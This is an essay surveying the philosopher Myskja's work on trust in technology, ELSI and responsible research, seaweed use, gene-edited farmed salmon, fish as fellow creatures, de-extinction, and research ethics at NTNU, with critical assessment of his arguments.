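Researchers on healthcare AI use the word "trust" more loosely. *Between map and maze* (2026) reviews 82 papers; 12 describe trust as a belief or confidence in AI, and 19 describe it as an attitude of the person who trusts. Some say people can trust even untrustworthy systems. Myskja's term "lazy trust" also allows for this, because trust can be real but misplaced. By contrast, *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* (2025), which came out of an expert workshop, describes trust in philosophy as a relationship between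 persons.

None of the 32 works PhilArchive lists for Myskja has AI in its title. He doesn't appear to have said anything publicly about superintelligence or AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

### Trust and risk

The 2024 article starts from a claim by supporters of biotechnology that the public has a duty to trust it because the world needs it to feed a growing population. Philosophers have mostly asked when it is rational to trust, or argued that we ought to be trustworthy, and have paid little attention to whether we can have a duty to trust.

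Myskja begins by distinguishing trust from risk-taking. Suppose I leave my valuables on a crowded beach while I swim. If I trust the people there, I don't see myself as taking a risk, and I will feel let down if someone steals my wallet. If I suspect that some of them are dishonest and swim anyway, I do take a risk. A theft may then make me angry, perhaps at my own carelessness, but I won't feel let down. An observer could call me vulnerable in both cases, so the difference lies in how I see the people around me.

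This view of trust differs from Luhmann's, even though Myskja borrows the idea of institutionalised distrust from him. According to *Silencing trust*, Luhmann thought that we trust when we are aware of a risk and accept it for what we may gain. The view also departs from Myskja's own 2020 article, which described trust as making oneself vulnerable. The new view better explains why being betrayed feels worse than losing a bet.

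It is harder to combine with reflexive trust, since considering whether people deserve trust means considering that they might not. Myskja answers that reflection comes first. He knows the beach in his hometown, so his trust there is reflexive, but the same behaviour abroad would be blind trust until he got to know the locals. Once he has good grounds, he should lower his guard, because someone who keeps checking doesn't trust.

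Myskja lists four kinds of trust among competent adults. Two are lazy trust and the blind trust of someone with no choice, such as a driver who is running out of petrol and has only one station to go to. Prudential trust is a sensible bet, like accepting an app's terms without reading them because similar apps have caused no trouble, though he admits that it shades into laziness. Moral trust is placed because it is right to do so, as in a close friendship. Reflexive trust is not on the list, presumably because it describes how we place our trust.

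### From the state to technology

Myskja accepts that we feel let down by people but only disappointed by a broken dishwasher, and that a machine can't take responsibility. But he argues that "technology" can also mean the practices, norms and institutions around the machines, which include people we can trust. For genetically modified food, these include university researchers, companies and regulators. In surveys, people say they trust the researchers most. Distrust of one group can spread to the technology as a whole, for instance if people suspect that regulators are too ready to believe what companies tell them.

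To show that we can have a duty to trust such an institution, Myskja turns again to Kant's political philosophy. His argument has six steps:

1. Everyone has an innate right to freedom, which only a state governed by law can secure. We therefore have a duty to enter such a state and to uphold it.
2. A state consists of institutions that it needs in order to function, so we have a duty to uphold them too.
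3. Upholding an institution means taking part in it, and taking part means trusting it.
4. This trust must be reflexive and leave room for the public criticism that Kant defended. We have no duty to trust an institution that prevents it.
5. A modern state can't function without certain technologies, so these belong among the institutions we must uphold.
6. We therefore have a duty to place reflexive trust in those technologies, provided that they serve society as a whole and are open to organised criticism.

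Supporters of biotechnology argue that we must trust it because we need it to feed the world. Myskja points out that this argument persuades only people who already trust the biotechnologists who say we need it.

Myskja thinks individuals can't do the necessary reflection alone, and again calls for institutionalised distrust, this time under public control. In the article, he says we should stop checking a technology once we have good reason to trust it, but also that we should examine it critically while we use it. Both are possible under institutionalised distrust if specialists keep looking for faults while everyone else uses the technology.

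Safety tests, such as those overseen by the European Food Safety Authority, are one form of organised distrust. Myskja argues that they support only negative social trust, the expectation that others will not harm us. This trust lets a sunbather lie on the beach without worrying about being attacked. Positive social trust is the expectation that others will help, for example if the sunbather gets into trouble in the water.

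The supposed duty to trust biotechnology depends on a promise of benefits, so it requires positive trust. A test can show that a kind of maize is safe to eat without showing whether it will reduce hunger or who will control the seed. Myskja cites research suggesting that such questions may worry critics more than safety does. He therefore wants public bodies to assess issues other than safety, in assessments like those Norwegian law already requires. He also suggests that long experience with gene modification may justify simpler safety testing.

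### Objections

The argument has not yet attracted much discussion. PhilArchive lists no citations of the 2024 article and three of the one on medicine.

In the article, Myskja answers an objection from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. As he describes her view, organisations are not persons in the full sense, and we don't have the moral expectations of them that we have of people we trust. When organisations fail, we are disappointed, as we are with a dishwasher, so she would drop the distinction between trust and reliance in their case. Myskja replies that people condemn politicians who lie, and that minorities whom the police treat badly are morally outraged even if they never trusted the police.

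These examples show that we hold institutions to moral standards, which is enough to answer Hawley as he presents her, but not that we trust them. The police example even suggests the opposite, because people are outraged at the police without trusting them. Myskja can still say that institutions are the sort of thing we could trust, which is all he needs to show at this point.

The weakest step is the claim that upholding an institution means trusting it. People pay their taxes, obey the law and vote while distrusting the government, and auditors help uphold institutions by distrusting them. Kant said that even a nation of devils could set up a republic out of self-interest, a remark Myskja cites in 2008. If he was right, a state can function without much trust between its citizens and its institutions.

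Myskja could reply that no institution survives if everybody distrusts it. He notes that some policies need far more than a majority to cooperate. Herd immunity, for example, requires vaccinating about 95% of people against measles and 80% against polio. But someone can take a vaccine without trusting the people who made it, so the argument supports a duty to take part better than a duty to trust.

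It is also doubtful that anyone can trust out of duty. On the 2024 account, trusting usually involves feeling safe, and people can't decide to feel safe. Myskja says that a person who lowers their guard because they have no choice is hoping, not trusting. If "ought" implies "can", the duty may have to be limited to considering the evidence fairly and giving up suspicions it doesn't support. That would still count against someone who rejects a well-tested vaccine because of a rumour.

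Even if every step holds, the conclusion may not cover food biotechnology, Myskja's main example. Electricity and clean water are essential to a modern state, but Norway has managed with very little genetically modified food. Myskja never shows that this technology is essential, so on his argument the public does not yet have a duty to trust it. This is a good answer to the supporters he began with.

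Myskja says he trusts the testers, though he doesn't know them, because of the attitude expressed in their systematic search. But a determined search can still fail if the testers lack competence or depend on the company's data, and he raises both possibilities about regulators himself. An agency set up to supervise the testers would need supervision too. It seems more promising to have courts, journalists and rival scientists who can expose the testers' mistakes and each other's. Myskja asks for public control and access to information, but doesn't describe how either would work.

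The details determine whether the trust is reflexive or lazy. The airline passenger relies on an agency to be distrustful on her behalf, which is better than lazy trust only if she would probably hear about it if the agency failed.

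## Responsible innovation, edited animals and research ethics, 2014 to 2026

According to Myskja's theory of trust, somebody has to look for faults in new technology. Ethicists and social scientists could help, but their work is often funded by the programmes that develop the technology. The Human Genome Project set this pattern by spending 125 million dollars from 1990 to 2003 on research into the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of mapping human DNA, such as threats to genetic privacy. European programmes later replaced "implications" with "aspects" and called such research ELSA.

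In 2012 a group of researchers who had met in British seminars on synthetic biology published what became known as the post-ELSI manifesto. They complained that projects cast social scientists as "joyless, humourless 'nay sayers'" who work out the consequences of other people's inventions. They wanted social and natural scientists to work together on design and development. The anthropologists Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett made the more serious charge that the genome project's funders had supported ELSI research only on condition that it kept to social consequences and left the science alone.

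Myskja, Nydal and Myhr (2014), in *We have never been ELSI researchers*, reject the call to replace ELSI research. Their title adapts Bruno Latour's *We Have Never Been Modern*, which argues that modern people claim to keep nature and society apart while constantly mixing them. Myskja and his co-authors argue that the critics have invented a uniform, passive kind of ELSI research to have something to replace. Several early ELSI projects questioned the genome project's goals, and *The Code of Codes*, an early ELSI book, included three outside critics.

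The political theorist Langdon Winner told the US Congress in 2003 that people who study the ethics of new technology drift towards comfortable questions and "rarely say 'no'". Myskja and colleagues reply that this claim is trivial if it describes a few researchers and undocumented if it describes the whole field. They add that Winner and the manifesto can't both be right, since his complaint is that these researchers say no too rarely and the manifesto's is that they say it too often.

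This is a fair demand, but their own evidence is also rather thin. They quote James Watson, who announced the ELSI programme in 1988, on the need to think about outcomes from the start, but this shows at most what he intended. They also report Eric Juengst's observation that the programme's aims ruled out research questioning the genome project itself, which comes close to what Rabinow and Bennett alleged. They describe ELSI as "post-ELSI" from the beginning, but also say that it developed such strategies gradually. The second description is more plausible and is enough for their argument.

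Myskja and colleagues trace this gradual change from "ELSA 1" to "ELSA 2". Some ethical problems of gene mapping were clear when the work began. With nanotechnology, funders asked for ethical research before anyone knew what the problems would be, so it made sense to follow the scientists as they worked. But Myskja and colleagues think this approach should supplement the older methods. The field still needs philosophers and lawyers who analyse arguments, social scientists who study opinions and practices, and scientists who understand the technical details. Some questions are easier to see from outside a project, for instance by using Kantian ethics.

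Myskja, Nydal and Myhr's practical worry is about funding, because the Research Council of Norway had begun to ask for ELSA work inside scientific projects and the EU's plans for Horizon 2020 suggested a similar approach. They had received several such grants themselves, but they also wanted independent scrutiny. This is their most convincing point, because an ethicist whose salary depends on a project is badly placed to argue that it should stop. In *From ethics of restriction to ethics of construction* (2015), Nydal, Myskja and Myhr compare two successive Norwegian programmes and warn that policies based only on post-ELSI thinking risk "reinventing the wheel of collaboration".

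### Socratic dialogue with life scientists

The EU's new label for this kind of work was responsible research and innovation (RRI), in which researchers are meant to consider the aims and social effects of their work while they do it. Delgado and Åm (2018), in *Experiments in interdisciplinarity*, argue that nobody can say in advance what RRI will involve in a particular project, so natural and social scientists have to find out together. Braun, Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Readiness Thinking Process 2.0*, warn that frameworks for assessing the social side of research often risk reducing reflection to checklists.

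Myskja and Alexander Myklebust, a philosopher at NTNU, took a less formal approach in *Socratic dialogue on responsible innovation* (2022). They held two group sessions with researchers in an interdisciplinary life-science project and discussed with them what responsibility in research and innovation involves, rather than giving them a list of norms. Myskja also supervised Myklebust's doctoral thesis, *A philosophical interpretation of the development of neo-Schumpeterian theory and policy* (2022).

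Myskja and Myklebust adapted the method from the Danish psychologist Svend Brinkmann, who calls it epistemic interviewing. *From Doxastic to Epistemic* explains that both sides in such an interview challenge each other's assumptions to understand the subject better, whereas most interviewers want to know what people think or have experienced. The model is Socrates, who pointed out contradictions in what people told him and was prepared to end in puzzlement. The two therefore took part in the discussions instead of observing them.

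They argue that the method both produces knowledge and makes researchers more reflective, and they offer it as a supplement to other RRI methods. Two sessions can't show whether anyone later did research differently. Philosophers are also better trained than biologists in this kind of argument, so a scientist might concede a point without being wrong. *Respondents as Interlocutors* describes Brinkmann's model as valuable but in need of further development, and draws on deliberative democracy to develop it.

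Still, the method improves on the focus groups that Myskja recommended for biobanks in 2007, because participants who think they have been misunderstood can object immediately.

Myklebust has continued to work on RRI. In *Commitment Issues in Science & Technology Studies*, Haugland and Myklebust (2026) examine how RRI became part of EU policy and, according to their subtitle, defend "the necessity of compromising one's principles".

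### Learning to value seaweed

Myskja's work inside scientific projects included a study of seaweed with Sophia Efstathiou, which was the ELSA part of a project on substances from marine plants. In *Appreciation through Use* (2018), they argue that industrial use of nature can lead people to value it for its own sake.

Their evidence is the history of Norwegian seaweed. In the early Viking period people fed it to animals and spread it on fields. Later they burned it and used the ash to make glass and then iodine. In 1961 a factory opened in Haugesund to produce alginate, a gum extracted from seaweed. At first people cut the plants by hand from small boats, using a long pole with a blade and a net. One interviewee compared this to picking berries. As demand grew, the industry turned to *Laminaria hyperborea*, a large, thick-stemmed kelp that boats could harvest mechanically.

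This kelp forms dense underwater forests that shelter many plants and animals. After mechanisation, regulators began to consider the forests' beauty and environmental importance. The sale of the industry to American owners then made people see kelp as a national resource. Efstathiou and Myskja use "appreciation" because it can mean setting a price on something, judging it to be good or understanding it better. They think the three develop together, in what they call an "ecology of values".

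The history makes it believable that industry drew attention to the forests. But people may have noticed the forests mainly because the dredging threatened them, just as an oil spill can teach people to value a coastline. The argument counts against the view that industry only makes people care less about nature. It doesn't show that the harvesting was worth the damage, or that people couldn't have learned the same from divers and marine biologists.

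Albrecht (2023), in *A Norwegian seaweed utopia?*, describes how policy narratives present seaweed farming as a remedy for global and local problems. Myskja and Gitte Koksvik asked in the title of a 2022 conference paper whether sustainable seaweed food and feed were "hope or hype".

### Editing farmed salmon

From 2019 to 2022 Myskja led CRISPRsalmon, a project on editing the genomes of farmed salmon. One possible use is to make the fish sterile by preventing them from forming the cells that become eggs and sperm, so that escaped fish could not breed with wild salmon. The project's NTNU web page, *Genome editing*, lists three questions: what relationship people have with salmon, whether and on what conditions it is socially and morally acceptable to edit them, and whether editing could make farming more sustainable.

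The team interviewed hobby fishers, people in the salmon industry and consumers, partly in focus groups, and used the answers in its own moral analysis. Hannah Winther, who wrote her NTNU doctoral thesis on the subject, was lead author of the main interview study.

CRISPR can change an organism without adding genes from another species, which is why some people call it an "ethical game-changer". If people mainly object to crossing species borders, editing should meet much less resistance. In *A social and ethical game-changer?*, Winther, Blix and colleagues (2023) found that species borders mattered to the Norwegians they interviewed, but that the main objections were to how the technology would be used and its consequences. The interviewees relied on principles and also weighed moral benefits against moral drawbacks. Winther and colleagues conclude that people could accept edits with important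 environmental or ethical benefits.

This result fits Myskja's 2006 article on the strawberry, in which he ultimately gave the species border less weight than the novelty of the trait. An interview study can't show how common these views are in Norway, and people may judge a real product differently from an imagined one.

In a separate article, Winther examines appeals to naturalness in the interviews and focus groups. People meant at least two things by "natural": that a fish lives according to the nature of its species, and that humans have not affected it. The two can conflict, since a sterile salmon can't live a full salmon life but would help keep wild salmon free of human influence.

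The project also tried to adapt Norway's official sustainability criteria to edited fish. NTNU reports that the team wanted to include animal welfare, arguing that a sustainable activity must be morally defensible and that poor welfare is not. The team also drew on *birgejupmi*, a Sami idea of sustainable living and resource management. Defining sustainability this broadly has a drawback, because the Gene Technology Act already has a separate ethics criterion, which would be redundant if everything immoral were also unsustainable.

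Myskja now leads a follow-up project, "Non-safety assessments of genome-edited animals", which the Research Council of Norway is funding from 2023 to 2026. In 2025 he and Winther published a feature article, "Er løsningen å fikse fisken?" ("Is the solution to fix the fish?"). The question matters because many problems of farmed salmon come from conditions on the farms. Breeding a fish that tolerates crowding better might reduce its suffering, but it would also remove a reason to give it more space.

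### Fish as fellow creatures

Most philosophers who defend animals start from what animals can do or feel. Peter Singer argues that any being that can suffer has interests, and that we must count these equally with similar human interests. Tom Regan argues that animals have rights if they have beliefs, desires and a life that can go well or badly for them. On both views, we must know what a fish is capable of before we can work out what we owe it.

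Winther and Myskja follow the American philosopher Cora Diamond instead. Diamond points out that we don't eat our dead, even when someone has died in an accident and the meat would be good. A corpse has no interests, so its capacities can't explain this. Not eating people is part of how we understand what a human being is. Diamond thinks that we can likewise see animals as fellow creatures who share life with us, and that this way of seeing them guides how we treat them.

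Fish are hard to think of as fellow creatures because they are cold and slimy, live out of sight and have no facial expressions that we can read. According to NTNU, the Norwegian industry calls them "biomass" and counts their deaths in tonnes. But salmon appear in Norse and Sami mythology, and people who fish or work with them recognise something special about them. Based on the interviews, the project concluded that it makes sense to think of fish as fellow creatures, and that this should affect how people treat them.

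Winther and Myskja developed the idea in "Fish as fellow creatures: A matter of moral attention" (2023). Its abstract on PhilArchive mentions growing evidence that fish have perceptual and social capacities comparable to those of animals we already consider morally significant. Singer and Regan would see such evidence as the main reason to treat fish better. The relational approach can explain why this evidence has changed so little, because people can accept that fish feel pain and still see them only as biomass.

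Relationships seem a poor foundation for ethics, though, if they depend on what people happen to care about, since a fish farmer who sees salmon as biomass also has a relationship with them. Winther and Myskja's emphasis on attention suggests that the farmer is failing to see what is there. Winther's thesis, *Ethics of the Artifishial* (2024), draws on Iris Murdoch, for whom moral progress often consists in looking at something more patiently and justly. But if the farmer overlooks something, it must be something about the fish, such as its pain or fear. Careful attention to a fish therefore includes noticing its capacities, so the two approaches are less opposed than they seem.

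Seeing fish as fellow creatures also doesn't settle whether we may kill them, since anglers may respect salmon and still catch them. The idea seems to count more clearly against treating fish as a uniform mass, and here technology might make a difference. In September 2022 Myskja and Matilde Fordelsen Trøite gave a paper in Edinburgh called "Ethics through technology", about using facial recognition to tell farmed salmon apart. Workers who can identify each fish could notice when one is ill, and might begin to think of the salmon as individuals. They might equally treat the data as a better way to manage biomass. As with kelp, a tool for using nature could, but won't necessarily, change what people see in it.

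### Virtue ethics and de-extinction

It may seem odd for a Kantian to turn to Diamond. Kant held that only rational beings are ends in themselves. He condemned cruelty to animals because it dulls the sympathy that helps us treat people well, and he classed our duties regarding animals as duties to ourselves. Many readers think this is the wrong reason, since kicking a dog seems to wrong the dog.

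Virtue ethicists, in a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, ask what a person of good character would do. They can condemn cruelty or arrogance without first deciding whether the victim is rational. According to the Research Council of Norway, CRISPRsalmon's plan included animal and virtue ethics from the outset. Myskja gave a talk on "Salmon-related virtues" in June 2023.

A month earlier he had spoken in Copenhagen under the title "Kantianism for people, virtue ethics for animals?" The title adapts Robert Nozick's phrase "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", which describes the position that we may sacrifice an animal, but not a person, for the greater good of others. Replacing utilitarianism with virtue ethics removes the implication that we may sacrifice animals this way, because a good person does not simply add up benefits.

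Myskja's title ends in a question mark, and he hasn't kept strictly to this division. In 2021 he and Trøite offered Kantian interpretations of "respect" and "intrinsic value", two terms connected with Norway's Animal Welfare Act. Kant also wrote at length about virtue, and Myskja's book on Beckett was already about cultivating character. The two theories can therefore be combined up to a point. This is harder in regulation, because an authority can limit how much pain an edit may cause, but "act with humility" is difficult to enforce.

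Myskja's latest work in this area concerns de-extinction, the attempt to bring back extinct species, or animals much like them, for instance by editing the genome of a living relative. He had already written with Winther about editing threatened species. In 2025 he and Mickey Gjerris, a Danish ethicist and partner in CRISPRsalmon, published "Playing Jesus to Save Species: A Virtue Ethics Approach to Biotech De-Extinction Projects", followed by a popular article, "Love in the age of de-extinction". The first title alludes to the old complaint that genetic engineers "play God", and presumably names Jesus because he raised the dead. In 2006 Myskja had interpreted that complaint as an objection to hubris, a character flaw.

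A virtue ethicist would judge such a project mainly by the attitude it expresses, which might be care for what humans have destroyed or a refusal to accept that some losses are final. Defenders of de-extinction usually argue from results, saying that a recreated animal could fill a gap in an ecosystem and that the methods could help species close to extinction. Some add that we owe nature repair for extinctions we caused. That argument appeals to character, so virtue ethics doesn't automatically favour the critics. A humble person might decide against recreating the mammoth but use the same methods to save an endangered frog. Much depends on whether the people involved also protect habitats, without which a revived species would soon disappear again.

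### Research ethics at NTNU

Myskja has also commented on the conduct of researchers, including those at his own university. In August 2018 he spoke to NTNU's board about the university's ethical challenges. The next day the newspaper *Universitetsavisa* published an interview with him under a headline describing NTNU as immature about ethics. A year later he, Nydal and Berge Solberg published a chapter on conflicts of interest in research. He has taught research ethics to doctoral students in medicine and the social sciences.

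NTNU lists five interviews with him between 2023 and 2025 in *Khrono*, a Norwegian newspaper about higher education. The first, in May 2023, accompanied a report on a petition against a ruling on self-plagiarism, the reuse of one's own earlier work without saying so. An interview in October 2024 was about the appointment of people to examine the work of Norway's most prolific researcher, and one that December was about a finding that half of students feared being caught for cheating they had not done. A report in May 2025 was about reuse that had gone undetected in a case involving 60 NTNU co-authors.

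The most recent, from 8 December 2025, has the headline "Forskningsetisk utvalg ga en klar anbefaling. NTNU vil ikke følge den" ("Research ethics committee gave a clear recommendation. NTNU will not follow it"). A university may have good reasons to reject such advice, but a committee that can only advise depends on the university to act on its findings, so outsiders need to know those reasons before they can judge whether to trust the university.
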